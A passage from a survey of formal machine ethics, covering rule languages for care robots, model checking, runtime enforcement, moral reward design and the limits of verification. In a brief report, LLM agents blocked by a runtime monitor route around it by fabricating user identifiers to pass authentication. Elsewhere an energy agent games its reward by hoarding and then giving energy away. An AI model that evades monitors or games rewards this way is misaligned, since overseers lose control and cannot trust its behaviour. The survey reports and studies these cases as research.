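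The repair also has a moral drawback, because it weakens a user's refusal of help after every fall to solve a problem that arises only in fires. The rule protects a user who refuses help after a minor fall from an unwanted call for only one minute, after which it neither forbids nor requires a call.

Calinescu and colleagues also found that R3 does not work for unconscious users, who cannot assent. They claim that the robot could never call for such a user. The ban as printed ends after four minutes, but that is still a long time to leave an unconscious person without help. The repaired rule forbids a call only if the user is responsive *and* does not assent. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

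### Checking pairs of rules and whole sets

Software can find such faults in two ways. Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a formal language for concurrent systems. An event called "tock" marks the passing of a unit of time. The process waits for the rule's trigger and then enforces the response. To compare two rules, a model checker runs both processes in parallel, and an event they share can happen only when both allow it. The checker searches for a state in which nothing more can happen, or in which only time can pass.

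One of their examples is a firefighting drone that must go home within a minute if its battery is critical, but must not go home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. In the counterexample, the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the drone reaches its deadline for going home while the alarm rule still forbids it to go. A fall in the second minute of a fire follows the same pattern, so this check should also catch the remaining conflict in ALMI's repaired rules. The model checker can also find redundant rules. If one rule requires the drone to sound an alarm within two seconds, a second rule that requires the same alarm with no deadline adds nothing.

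This method compares two rules at a time. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate a whole set of rules into first-order logic. Let $\mathcal{L}(R)$ be all the courses of events that obey every rule in the set $R$. Let $\mathcal{L}(p)$ be those that contain some desirable behaviour $p$, and $\mathcal{L}(c)$ those that contain some undesirable behaviour $c$. Two further faults are then:

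$$\text{over-restrictive: } \mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset \qquad\quad \text{insufficient: } \mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$$

For example, suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Together, these rules make it leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the stakeholders want the robot to stay for at least 30 minutes, the rules are over-restrictive, although neither rule alone prevents this. ALMI's repaired rules are insufficient if the stakeholders want to forbid the robot from calling support two minutes after a responsive user has refused a call.

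The check depends on stakeholders to think of the behaviours they want or fear. It also misses some conflicts that arise only in particular situations, so rules that pass may still conflict.

A counterexample made up of event names and tocks means little to most lawyers or ethicists. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the logic-based tool that leaves irrelevant sensor values out of its output. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tested it, and all four resolved faults faster than with the earlier version. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain counterexamples and suggest repairs. In a small study, one group of experts in law, ethics and psychology worked without the tool and fixed two of four faults in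 a set of ALMI rules in the 25 minutes allowed. Another group used the tool and fixed all four in twelve and a half minutes.

The study measured how quickly people removed faults, not whether the new rules were better. The tool can suggest deleting a rule as a repair. Deleting R3 would end the conflict with the fire rule, but the robot would then have no duty to call for help after a fall.

### Building and verifying the robot

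In the fourth stage, developers use the rules to label the robot's training data and to write guardrails, which are programs that check its decisions while it runs. The guardrail for falls that Calinescu and colleagues describe doesn't match their repaired rule. It blocks a call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies, such as the one for fires, so an unconscious user would again get no help.

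The fifth stage should catch mistakes of this kind. Engineers model the robot's software as state machines in a language called RoboChart, and a model checker tests whether every run obeys the rules. In one design, the robot puts its current task ahead of emergencies. In the counterexample, the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, and five tocks pass before it calls for support. R3 allows only four minutes, so the team has to change the design. Once a model passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from it.

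### Enforcing nine rules at run time

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, present SLEEC@run.time, which applies the rules while the robot is working. Their scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, with nine rules about training, meals and medical data. The enforcement software is separate from the robot's own control software, which may include learned components, and repeats four steps:

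1. Monitor: it converts sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26 °C or more counts as "too warm".
2. Analyse: it runs a formal model of the rules to find out which ones apply.
3. Plan: the model returns the resulting obligations, such as "alert the nurse".
4. Execute: it converts the obligations into tasks, which override whatever the robot was going to do.

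The formal model is an abstract state machine, a program whose steps have the form "if this condition holds, make these updates". Developers can test the model in advance, for instance to check that it never requires the robot to open and close a door at the same time. The same model then runs with the robot, and developers can replace it without changing the rest of the software.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions. In every case, the software returned the obligations that the rules imply. It took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, and running the model took less than 2 milliseconds of the average. In further tests with artificial rules, the model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed below 300 milliseconds for about 300 clauses. These delays are negligible for a robot that reminds people to eat.

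These tests simulated the robot's perception and actions on a small wheeled robot, and the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, though this version didn't yet implement time limits.

Since the expected results came from the rules, the tests show that the software applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are good. Two of the printed rules have problems that such tests cannot reveal.

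The first problem is in the rule demonstrated on ARI. If a patient is not exercising, the robot should show the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

SLEEC@run.time uses Troquard and colleagues' reading, in which an exception applies only if all the earlier ones hold. If a patient finishes every repetition but hurts a knee, the first exception doesn't hold, so the third doesn't apply and the robot shows the next exercise. Under Yaman and colleagues' reading, it would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order of exceptions to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. But a robot that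 has detected an injury should not have to encourage the patient before calling a nurse.

The second problem arises when a patient wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot should ask whether the door may stay open, but an exception tells it to do nothing if "permission was not asked". At the start nobody has asked, so the exception applies and the robot never asks. The exception was presumably meant to apply when the robot has already asked. The warm-room condition came from interviews with four experts, who generally found the rules clear and correct.

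### When the robot mishears

Everything so far assumes that the robot perceives the situation correctly. Under ALMI's repaired rule for falls, mistakes about the user have these effects:

| The user | The robot's reading | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses help | The user assents | Call within 4 minutes |
| Wants help | The user refuses | Do not call for 1 minute, then nothing |
| Is unconscious | The user refuses | Do not call for 1 minute, then nothing |

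The first mistake leads to an unwanted call. The other two are much more dangerous, because the rule never requires a call after the minute is up. If the robot mistook a voice on television for the user's, it could leave an unconscious person on the floor indefinitely without breaking the rule. Verification would not reveal this, because Yaman and colleagues' check compares the rule and the robot's design using the same values for each measure, without testing whether those values are true. The 750 simulated cases would not reveal it either, because they bypassed the robot's sensors.

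The timing of assent is another difficulty. Both formal versions of the language evaluate a rule's conditions using the measures at the moment of the trigger, here the fall. If a dazed user says no and changes their mind half a minute later, the rule still treats them as refusing. Calinescu and colleagues note a related mismatch between consent, which can last for days or weeks, and a robot's decision cycle, which takes a fraction of a second. One solution would be to make a request for help an event with its own rule, such as "when the user asks for help, call within two minutes".

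A yes-or-no measure also hides the robot's uncertainty. The rule language allows scales, so designers could classify assent as refused, unclear or given, and require a call if assent remains unclear. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses degrees in its version of the curtain rule. The user scores each type of clothing, for example 0.4 for a shirt, 0.5 for trousers and 1 for a dress, and sets a threshold for being dressed, such as 0.8. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains. Users can thus apply their own standards of modesty, but if the robot mistakes a towel for a dress, it will still open the curtains.

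### Whose norms enter the rules

Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. The ALMI project chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Feng and colleagues tested their method on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, and found 62 faults. But the stakeholders who wrote those rules were eight of the paper's own authors, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. The four experts who reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules were all academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and none was interviewed as a patient or a nurse.

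Patients might well object to some of the rules. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat, unless their glucose is low. De Sanctis and colleagues note that this rule limits the patient's autonomy and dignity for the sake of their health. A patient's view should carry a lot of weight in deciding whether this is morally justified, especially as many adults with diabetes decide for themselves what to eat.

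The experts disagreed about why the robot may not share medical data without the patient's consent. Two thought that this rule protects autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the third expert's view. The robot behaves the same way on either view, but the reason could matter if the law changed to allow more sharing. A rule based only on the law could then change too, whereas one based on autonomy should stay.

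Asking patients to approve the text of the rules would help but would not be enough, since people could also have approved the smart home's model without noticing that it would block an evacuation. SLEEC@run.time offers another way to include patients' values, because an operator can load different rules for each patient. But every change can create new conflicts, so somebody has to repeat the checks before loading the new rules. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to adapt robots to new norms during use while keeping the guarantees established during development.

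## Learning agents and language models under explicit moral rules

Rules written for one care robot have to be written again for the next kind of robot. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed two approaches to developing general methods for moral decisions, which could improve many different programs at once, as a better planning algorithm can. The first extends game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do. The second trains a program on cases that people have judged.

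### Moral solutions to games

Conitzer and colleagues start from the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and can hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to player 2, who can return as much as he likes. If both players care only about their own money, player 2 returns nothing. Player 1 foresees this and hands over nothing. But in experiments, people generally give money in both roles.

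Most people think that player 2 owes something to a person who has trusted him, so what he ought to do depends on what player 1 has already done. Adding altruism to the players' payoffs misses this part of the explanation. Conitzer and two colleagues had earlier developed a method that takes it into account. The method solves the game, changes the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solves the game again. Player 2 now wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have had under the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have had.

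Suppose player 1 can hand over $0, $50 or $100, and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. The rule then gives these results:

| Round | Least that player 2 wants player 1 to have | Player 1 hands over | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | $0 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| 3 | $150 | $100 | $200 | $200 | $100 |

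A fourth round changes nothing. Both players end up $100 better off than in the selfish solution. The method applies only to two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened so far.

An ordinary game tree contains decision points, available acts and payoffs, but leaves out some things that matter morally. In one example, a runaway train will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it, in which case it will kill player 3. One person dies either way, so the two branches of the tree are mirror images. Yet many people think it would be wrong to divert the train, because player 1 would then be doing harm rather than merely allowing it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one act at each decision point as "passive". The passive act is easy to identify for a bystander next to a lever, but harder for a self-driving car, which steers all the time, so that staying in its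 lane is arguably as much an act as leaving it.

The tree also omits what people deserve for reasons outside the game, such as an earlier crime.

### Learning from judged cases

In the second approach, people judge a set of cases, and a program learns to predict their judgments from features of each case. For a car about to crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. A general framework needs features that apply in many fields. Conitzer and colleagues suggest looking for them in moral psychology, for instance in a list of five "foundations" of morality: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The program could classify an act as wrong or not wrong, estimate how wrong it is, or estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

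Some critics think that such a program could never be morally better than the people who judged the cases. Conitzer and colleagues reply that if it combines many people's views, one person's peculiar mistakes will have little effect. This is true, but mistakes that most of those people share would remain.

The game-theoretic and machine-learning approaches can also support each other. The verdict of a game-theoretic method can serve as one more feature for the learning program. If adding a feature for which act is passive then greatly improves the program's predictions of people's judgments, researchers have found something their game theory lacks. In a later talk, *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer still saw no broadly accepted mathematical framework for moral reasoning.

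### Judging agents as teachers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose those that bring higher rewards. In the studies that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, researchers most often built the ethics into the reward. But a reward formula can be hard to read, especially for regulators and users.

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, let judging agents work out the rewards from explicit moral rules. The learning agents manage energy for households, offices and schools on a simulated local grid. At each step, an agent decides how much energy to take from the grid, take from its own battery, store, give away, buy and sell. There are four judges, each with one value:

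- security of supply, which favours the comfort of the building's occupants;
- affordability, which opposes paying too much;
- inclusiveness, which favours equal comfort across buildings;
- environmental sustainability, which opposes exchanges with the national grid.

The judges use only one step of the ethical judgement process of Cointe and colleagues, the one that classifies acts as good or bad. Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, describes how their verdicts become a reward:

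1. A judge converts what the agent observed and did into logical statements, such as "buys 125 watt-hours".
2. The judge's rules classify each of the six amounts as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule for sustainability, buying up to 100 watt-hours is moral and buying more is immoral.
3. The judge's score is the share of moral verdicts among those that are not neutral. If all are neutral, the score is 0.5.
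4. The agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores.

If $J$ is the set of judges, and judge $j$ gives $m_j$ moral and $i_j$ immoral verdicts, the reward is:

$$r = \frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} \frac{m_j}{m_j + i_j}$$

Chaput gives an example with two judges and three amounts. The first judge's verdicts are moral, neutral and neutral, so the score is 1. The second judge's verdicts are immoral, immoral and moral, so the score is 1/3. The reward is the average, 2/3.

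In the experiments, the agents learned to follow the judges' rules, and Chaput and colleagues report that the method worked on both small and medium-sized grids. In some runs, the researchers added or removed judges partway through, and the agents adapted. A designer can therefore change the rules by editing only the judges, but the agents may keep acting under the old rules until they have adapted. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee moral compliance, because a low reward discourages an action without ruling it out.

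The rewards also lose information. If two judges give a score of 1 and the other two give 0, the reward is 0.5, the same as if all four had been neutral, so the agent cannot distinguish a serious conflict of values from a choice that doesn't matter. The rule about buying energy also treats 101 watt-hours and 2,500 watt-hours as equally immoral. An agent that has to buy more than 100 watt-hours gains nothing under this rule by keeping the amount low, though it may under the rules for affordability.

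In a later version, Chaput therefore gives the agents each judge's score separately. When an agent detects that it cannot satisfy all the values, it offers the user several options and learns which one the user prefers in that context. For example, a household might put comfort before cost in winter but not in summer.

Agents can also earn high rewards in ways the designer did not intend. For example, an agent could hoard energy at one step, give it away at the next, and be praised for its generosity. Chaput also tried judges that weigh arguments for and against an action. With these judges, a designer can add an argument that cancels the praise if the agent has just been hoarding, but only after noticing the trick.

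### Rules that feedback can revise

The grid agents have no access to the rules behind their rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) instead stores the rules in the learning agent, where feedback can change them. In the main example, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It could knock people on the bridge into the river, and others could fall in by accident. Anyone in the water soon drowns unless the robot rescues them.

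The robot's moral reasons are default rules, which apply unless something outweighs them. The form comes from John Horty, whose logic of obligation other researchers used for hospital robots and self-driving cars. Two of the rules are:

$$\delta_1: D \rightarrow \varphi_R \qquad\qquad \delta_2: B \rightarrow \varphi_C$$

$D$ means that someone is in the water, and $\varphi_R$ is the duty to rescue them. $B$ means that someone is on the bridge, and $\varphi_C$ is the duty not to push them off. If both $D$ and $B$ hold and the robot can fulfil both duties, it must do so. If it cannot fulfil both, a priority order over the rules determines which duty it has.

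Different modules turn these duties into behaviour. For the duty not to push, a "shield" removes every action that would break it, and the robot chooses among the rest. This is stricter than giving those actions a low reward, since the robot cannot choose them however much it would gain. A rescue takes a series of actions, so removing bad ones is not enough. A neural network trained for rescues takes over from the delivery program until the person is safe. The rescue has no comparable guarantee, because it depends on how well the network has learned.

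Suppose the robot hasn't yet learned the rule $\delta_1$ and drives past a drowning person. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells the robot it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. If two duties conflict and the judge objects to the robot's choice, the feedback can also change the priorities. Unlike a reward of 2/3, this feedback shows the agent what it did wrong, and people can read the resulting rules.

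Dargasz built a prototype in which a program with fixed rules served as the judge. The prototype learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and acted on those reasons. Dargasz also compared it with an agent from a rival approach to reinforcement learning. Such comparisons are unusual. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared their ethical agents only with agents that had no ethics.

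The rules don't account for how likely or how bad the consequences are, which Dargasz discusses as a weakness. In one of the thesis's examples, a robot has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, so it pushes someone off a bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably sound moral reasoning. But the push puts a second person in the water, and the robot may not have time to save both. Neither the two rules nor their ranking takes into account the chance of saving either person. The robot would learn a better ranking only if the judge objected.

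### Formal Raising: counting violations

Drechsler and Plump want to use explicit moral rules from the start of a language model's training. They build on a proposal to "raise" models by using training data that conveys values from the beginning, rather than adding values at the end. Their approach, Formal Raising, would add a program that checks the model's choices against formal rules and turns the results into training examples. So far, they have built only the part that compares actions, a short C program.

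Each rule has a priority, and some rules are also "hard". For each candidate action $a$, the program receives a label $v_i(a)$ for every rule $i$, which is 1 if the action violates the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The number of violations at priority level $\Pi$ is:

$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\ \pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

Unlike Ethan, the program for aircraft emergencies, this program checks the hard rules first. If only one of two actions violates a hard rule, it selects the other. Otherwise, it compares the actions much as Ethan compares plans, selecting the one with fewer violations at the highest level where the numbers differ. If the numbers are the same at every level, it reports a tie.

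In Drechsler and Plump's sample policy, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. These numbers only give a ranking, so protecting life does not count as twice as important as truthfulness. The policy treats non-discrimination as a hard rule.

The first example is an attacker who asks where a certain person is. Telling the truth violates the rule on life, while lying violates the rule on truthfulness. The violation counts for the two answers first differ at level 100, where the lie has none, so the program selects the lie. The program needs no explicit exception for lies that save lives, and it still records that the lie violates truthfulness. If a safe refusal were also possible, it would violate no rules and the program would select it.

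As with Ethan, the verdict depends entirely on the labels, which the program takes as given. Different assumptions about the same question lead to different answers:

| Assumption behind the labels | Truth violates | Lie violates | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a true answer puts the person in danger | Life | Truthfulness | Lie |
| The attacker is a harmless friend | Nothing | Truthfulness | Truth |
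| The attacker might see through a lie, so both answers are dangerous | Life | Life, truthfulness | Truth |

The second row is a factual mistake. The third is more worrying because its labels could be defensible. Suppose the attacker would see through one lie in ten. A true-or-false label cannot record that the truth is far more dangerous than the lie. The rule forbids "substantial danger", so whoever sets the labels must decide whether a one-in-ten chance is substantial. If they decide it is, the program tells the attacker where the person is.

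Drechsler and Plump point out the same limit in a case about manipulation, where an assistant could either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and a recommendation. The program selects the second option provided that somebody has correctly labelled the first as manipulative, since it cannot identify manipulation from the conversation.

Ties are useful because they show where a policy needs more detail. Two lies that send the attacker to different empty houses violate the same rules, so the program reports a tie instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A person or another program then has to decide, perhaps on grounds unrelated to ethics.

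The hard rules can have harsh results because they outrank every ordinary rule, including the one on life. If the program could avoid endangering someone's life only by discriminating, it would endanger the life. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rules with a case to which few people would object, where the program rejects a discriminatory action that would spare someone a minor inconvenience.

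### Checking what language-model agents do

Drechsler and Plump consider verifying the inner workings of a language model unrealistic with current techniques. They suggest specifying its behavior at its boundaries, such as its use of tools and memory. Researchers already do this for language-model agents, in which a model chooses and orders actions such as searching a database or making a payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing what such agents may do.

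The most common formal basis was temporal logic, which 13 of the studies used. A typical requirement is that an agent must authenticate a user before it opens the user's data:

$$\Box(\textit{opens data} \rightarrow \textit{authenticated})$$

An agent can satisfy this formula and still open data that it has no good reason to see. The work is mostly about such safety rules, not moral judgment. The survey does include Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles and comes closer to ethics. But Dantas and colleagues note that these principles have no formal meaning and may conflict, so nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them.

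Developers often lay out an agent's work as a graph of steps. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present a program that extracts this graph from the source code and searches it, much as a model checker searches the states of a robot. It can verify, for example, that every path to a sensitive tool includes a human approval step. Of 18 workflows they wrote as a benchmark, 27 percent had structural faults such as dead ends, and 55 percent failed a requirement for human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. The program also doesn't check whether the language model's output is true, and it can't detect whether the person who approves a step has read the request.

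Other tools check each action while the agent is running, as SLEEC@run.time does for care robots. But blocking unsafe actions one at a time can work poorly. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents found other unsafe ones, such as making up user identifiers to get past authentication.

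A tool called Agent-C had better results because it generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with a set of temporal rules from 83.7 to 100 percent and the model's score for useful work from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Both results come from single studies in narrow settings. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

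### Translating ethical text into logic

All these checks need formal rules, which few lawyers or nurses can write. A language model could translate the rules from ordinary text, but a formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. In a test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical in 96.1 percent of cases but matched the intended problem in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Even if errors are rare, a model checker can approve an unsafe plan when a rule has been mistranslated.

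Farjami and colleagues collected 103 cases to test ethical arguments, 47 of which involve reasoning typical of bioethics, such as weighing conflicting principles. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. In one, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. According to the explanation, the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so respect for autonomy no longer counts against treatment, and the benefit to the patient still counts in favour.

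A language model translates the case into logic. The proof assistant Isabelle checks that the formulas are grammatical and consistent, then tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, up to three times.

Farjami and colleagues tested two language models with four logics. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67 percent). First-order logic led to fewer grammatical errors and fewer successful proofs, but it did best on everyday reasoning. Two richer deontic logics, which can represent duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, led to more grammatical errors. The choice of logic therefore affects how many arguments pass, even for the same text.

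The 77.67 percent figure is the share of cases in which Isabelle could derive the conclusion, even if the language model had to add premises first, so it does not measure how accurately the model translated the text. For the confused patient, GPT-4o added roughly the premise that one ought to treat if the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies. That premise is very close to the conclusion, so the proof adds little support for it.

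The added premise happens to be reasonable, but Isabelle checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the model had to justify *withholding* the treatment, it could add the premise that any refusal outweighs any benefit, and Isabelle could accept that proof too.

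## What the frameworks share and what none of them can verify

The table below compares the ten cases, each under the name of its scenario. Where several groups worked on a case, the table describes the main framework.

| Case | Contents of the model | Source of the values | Result | Other agents as moral agents | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood's judgements | Beliefs, desires, moral rules, principles | Each agent's programmer | Which acts are right, one's own or another's | Yes | Simulated market with 70 traders |
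| Excuse for a meeting | Goals, ranked moral rules | Designer | Conditions to prove about the agent's program | No | Four excuses, worked by hand |
| Aircraft emergency | Plans, ranked concerns | Designer, with a planner that labels the plans | Proof that the agent violates a concern only if every other plan violates one at least as serious | No | 54 states (1.7 million for a related robot) |
| Trolley and burning house | Causes, intentions, utilities | Designer or users | Whether an act is permissible | No | Trolley case with 39 formulas |
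| False promise | Maxims, facts about the world | Designer, through the facts and the wording of the maxim | Whether a maxim is impermissible | Only as imagined followers of the same maxim | Three proofs on paper |
| Stolen insulin | Outcomes, probabilities, moral theories | Owners, regulators or people affected | The plan with the lowest score for indefensible outcomes | No | 286 combinations of state and time |
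| Motorway merge | Choices, possible futures and their values | Engineer, through the weights | Which duties a car has | Partly: others have duties, but no car can rely on them | One highway controller |
| Polluted river | Who can prevent which outcome | Designer, who states what is acceptable | Who is responsible, and whether somebody always is | Yes | Theorems and worked examples |
| Care robots | Triggers, duties, exceptions | Stakeholders, so far mostly researchers | Whether rules conflict and whether the robot obeys them | No | 233 rules for nine systems; 750 simulated cases |
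| Energy grid | Judges' rules, rewards | Designer, with users who settle conflicts | Learned behaviour, without a guarantee | Partly: judges assess the learners | Simulated medium-sized grid |

In five of the ten cases, an order of priority settles conflicts. Robin Hood ranks principles, the agent with the excuse ranks moral rules, and the aircraft ranks concerns. The insulin planner can rank whole theories, and in a care robot's rules a later exception overrides an earlier one. The package robot and Formal Raising, which also deal with learning systems, rank their rules too. Rankings are appealing because people can often agree that life matters more than property without agreeing how much more, and because a program can check a choice against a ranking by comparing options in pairs. But a strict ranking, like the aircraft's, allows no trade-offs.

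Most of the frameworks that treat other agents as moral agents do not prove anything about programs. The Robin Hood program produced verdicts and simulations, and the work on the river produced theorems about models. Researchers model-checked the aircraft's program, but they did not treat other agents as moral agents. The motorway case falls in between. This split is understandable, since a search that also covered every other agent's beliefs and values would grow very quickly. As a result, none of the ten cases includes a proof that a group of agents who judge one another will behave well together.

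The tests are small partly because verification can be slow. The aircraft's intruder scenario was quick to check, but *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) cites a 2016 study of an unmanned aircraft's ethical choices in which checking four properties took four days. Nallur therefore doubts that a model checker could keep up if the aircraft's context and policies changed in flight.

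### No verifier for every agent

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that no verifier can determine for every agent, from its program, whether it always follows a given moral code.

Jilk's agent works in cycles, in each of which it acts and then perceives something. A history $h$ is the record so far, and the agent's policy $P$ maps each history to the next act. A moral code is a set $G$ of good histories. The code is non-trivial if it allows some histories and forbids others, and viable if an agent can always stay within it. An agent passes if its act keeps every good history good, whatever it perceives next:

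$$\forall h \in G\ \ \forall x:\ \ (h, P(h), x) \in G$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Since the code is viable, some policy always obeys it.
2. Since the code forbids something, some other policy breaks it.
3. Some programs therefore pass and others fail. By Rice's theorem of 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a certain property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

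Suppose a robot must never enter a room without permission. A programmer makes it run an unrelated calculation in the background and break the rule if the calculation ever finishes. To predict whether the robot will break the rule, a verifier would have to predict whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can predict this for all calculations.

Jilk's definition of a viable code needs a small repair. It requires a good act for each possible next perception, but the agent has to act before it perceives. For example, a code might require an agent to call every coin toss correctly in advance. Each toss has a correct call, so the code counts as viable, but no agent can be sure of obeying it. A verifier for this code would be easy to write because it could always answer "no". The theorem holds if one assumes instead that at least one program always obeys the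 code.

The theorem applies equally to non-moral rules, such as one against ever displaying the letter Q, and Jilk calls the result unsurprising. Proofs about particular agents are still possible, since an agent that never acts, for instance, provably does nothing forbidden.

The theorem does not apply to the ten cases because they restrict the agent or the question. Mermet and Simon build agents from goal trees whose proof obligations suit a prover. The model checker's search of the aircraft's program ends because it covers only finitely many states. But, as Jilk points out, developers must repeat the proof whenever they change the program. For an agent that learns, the proof must cover everything the agent could learn.

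Another option is what Jilk calls a deontological governor, a separate program that allows an act only if the moral code permits it. Engineers could verify this small program once, and the agent behind it could then learn freely. The care robot's enforcement software and the package robot's shield work in roughly this way. For a governor to work, a program must be able to decide whether the code permits an act, and the code must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. New sensors or motors would require new rules.

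Agents that build other agents are the hardest case for governors. To allow only well-behaved successors, a governor would have to decide whether each successor will behave well, which is undecidable. It could instead require every successor to carry the same governor, but then all successors would need the same inputs and outputs. Jilk is also unsure whether a program could decide which acts count as installing the governor.

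Jilk leaves aside situations in which every option is bad, such as the aircraft's worst emergencies. But the theorem extends to them if an act counts as good whenever no available alternative is less unethical. An agent with finitely many options always has such an act, so the code is viable again.

### Moral problems that take too long to solve

A program that can answer a moral question in principle may take far too long to do so. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the computing time for moral problems grows with their size. A problem counts as tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, for instance in $n^2$ steps for an input of size $n$.

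Stenseke's results concern how hard it is for an ordinary computer to find the best possible answer to a well-defined problem, given the worst possible input. Many of them also assume that P does not equal NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, so under this assumption no program can solve one in polynomial time.

Consequentialism is easy to apply if an agent must choose one act and already knows the value of each outcome. With $n$ acts, it looks up $n$ values. The difficulty begins when acts combine. In the burning house, turning on the lights and ordering an evacuation achieve much more together than separately, and it matters which comes first. The number of possible plans then grows as follows, if the agent can perform each act at most once:

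| Available acts | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

If any plan could have any value, a program would have to check every plan to be sure of finding the best one, even if P equalled NP.

Real agents also have to predict outcomes and take other agents into account. Stenseke collects results for all three families of moral theory, including these:

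| Theory | Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Calculate the probability of an outcome in a network of causes | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Consequentialism | Find the best policy when the agent sees only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete over a finite period, undecidable over an infinite one |
| Deontology | Decide whether a set of statements can all be true | NP-complete in propositional logic, undecidable in first-order logic |
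| Deontology | Decide the same for statements in deontic stit logic | Undecidable |
| Any theory that considers other agents | Find the best joint plan for agents with different information | NEXP-hard |
| Virtue ethics | Find the rule that best fits examples containing errors | NP-hard, even for some simple kinds of rule |

NEXP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution whether or not P equals NP.

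The undecidability result for deontic stit logic concerns the family of logics that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used for self-driving cars. It doesn't affect their model checker, which only checks whether a formula is true in one given model, because the undecidable problem is deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model.

Virtue ethics appears in the table because Stenseke treats it as a theory about learning from experience. Learning doesn't always require many examples. Suppose one of $|H|$ candidate rules is correct, and a learner wants an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. It needs about this many examples:

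$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

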